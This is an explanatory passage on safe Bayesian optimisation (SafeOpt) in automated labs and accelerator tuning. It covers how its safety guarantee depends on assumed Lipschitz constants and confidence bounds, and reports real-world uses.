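For example, suppose a robot must add a reagent to a flask as fast as it can while keeping the flask below 80 °C. At 1.0 mL per minute, the temperature reaches at most 62 °C, which leaves a margin of 18 °C. If each extra mL per minute raises the peak by at most 20 °C, then rates up to $1.0 + 18/20 = 1.9$ mL per minute are safe. If a run at 1.9 mL per minute then reaches at most 70 °C, the remaining margin of 10 °C allows rates up to $1.9 + 10/20 = 2.4$ mL per minute.

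In this example, the limit is on temperature, but the laboratory probably wants to improve the yield. The original SafeOpt used one quantity as both the objective and the safety measure. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits that are separate from the objective.

Sui and colleagues proved that if the assumptions hold, all the experiments in a campaign are safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. With $\delta$ = 1%, the chance of even one unsafe experiment in 480 runs is at most 1%. The method also eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, but it may never find a better one on the far side of an unsafe region.

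### What the guarantee depends on

If the reaction speeds up sharply and each extra mL per minute adds 40 °C instead of 20 °C, the run at 1.9 could reach 98 °C. The error would be in the assumed value of $L$, not in the calculation. The laboratory can't simply measure $L$ first, because those measurements would also have to be safe.

The statistical model needs a plausible range around each prediction, and the formula in the original proof makes this range extremely wide. After ten measurements with $\delta$ = 5%, even a favourable case gives about

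$$\sqrt{300 \ln^3(10/0.05)} \approx 211$$

standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Almost nothing new would count as safe, so programmers have generally used a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that this shortcut removes the guarantee. When they ran SafeOpt on a simulated problem 10,000 times, 2,862 of these campaigns (29%) included an unsafe experiment, although they considered the test relatively easy.

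They offer two alternatives. One uses newer formulas that are narrow enough to be practical and still keep the guarantee, but it also needs a limit on a mathematical measure of the function's complexity, which few chemists could estimate. The other relies for safety on $L$, which is easier to interpret, for example as degrees per mL per minute. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues used a version of this method to tune the steering of a real self-driving car, which didn't leave the track or break any other safety limit.

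SafeOpt also assumes that an experiment doesn't change the conditions for the next one, so it can't represent a waste bottle filling up or a cooler gradually losing power. Tracking these changes requires a separate record of the laboratory state.

### Recent uses on real equipment

Particle accelerators are like automated laboratories in that operators adjust many settings on expensive equipment. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) describes tuning the LANSCE accelerator in New Mexico with an optimiser that could change a phase setting by at most 0.05° per step, within a total range of 1.0°. Crossing the whole range would take at least 20 steps. Whatever the optimiser predicts, the step limit prevents sudden changes and the total range keeps small changes from adding up to a large one.

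Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, similarly kept their optimiser within device limits and used interlocks that respond to beam loss. They set part of the machine with a digital twin and optimised only the rest, which cut the number of iterations by a factor of four to six. A laboratory that could do the same would also have fewer runs that might go wrong.

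Stricker and colleagues cite a case in which safe Bayesian optimisation reduced violations by about 80% while tuning an isotope separation, a large improvement that still left about a fifth of them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also notes safety violations caused by incorrect settings in the statistical model. It adds that known limits are easy to handle because software can check them before the experiment. The validator should therefore enforce every limit that people can write down, and leave only the unknown ones to the optimiser.

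*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes the same cautious approach of testing near the edge of the known safe region. This approach suits temperatures, flow rates and concentrations, where the distance between two settings is clear. It is harder to apply when a language model proposes a new reagent, because there is no obvious way to measure how far one chemical is from another. The laboratory could let the model suggest the reagent, have a chemist approve it and choose a safe starting amount, and then use the optimiser to adjust that amount.
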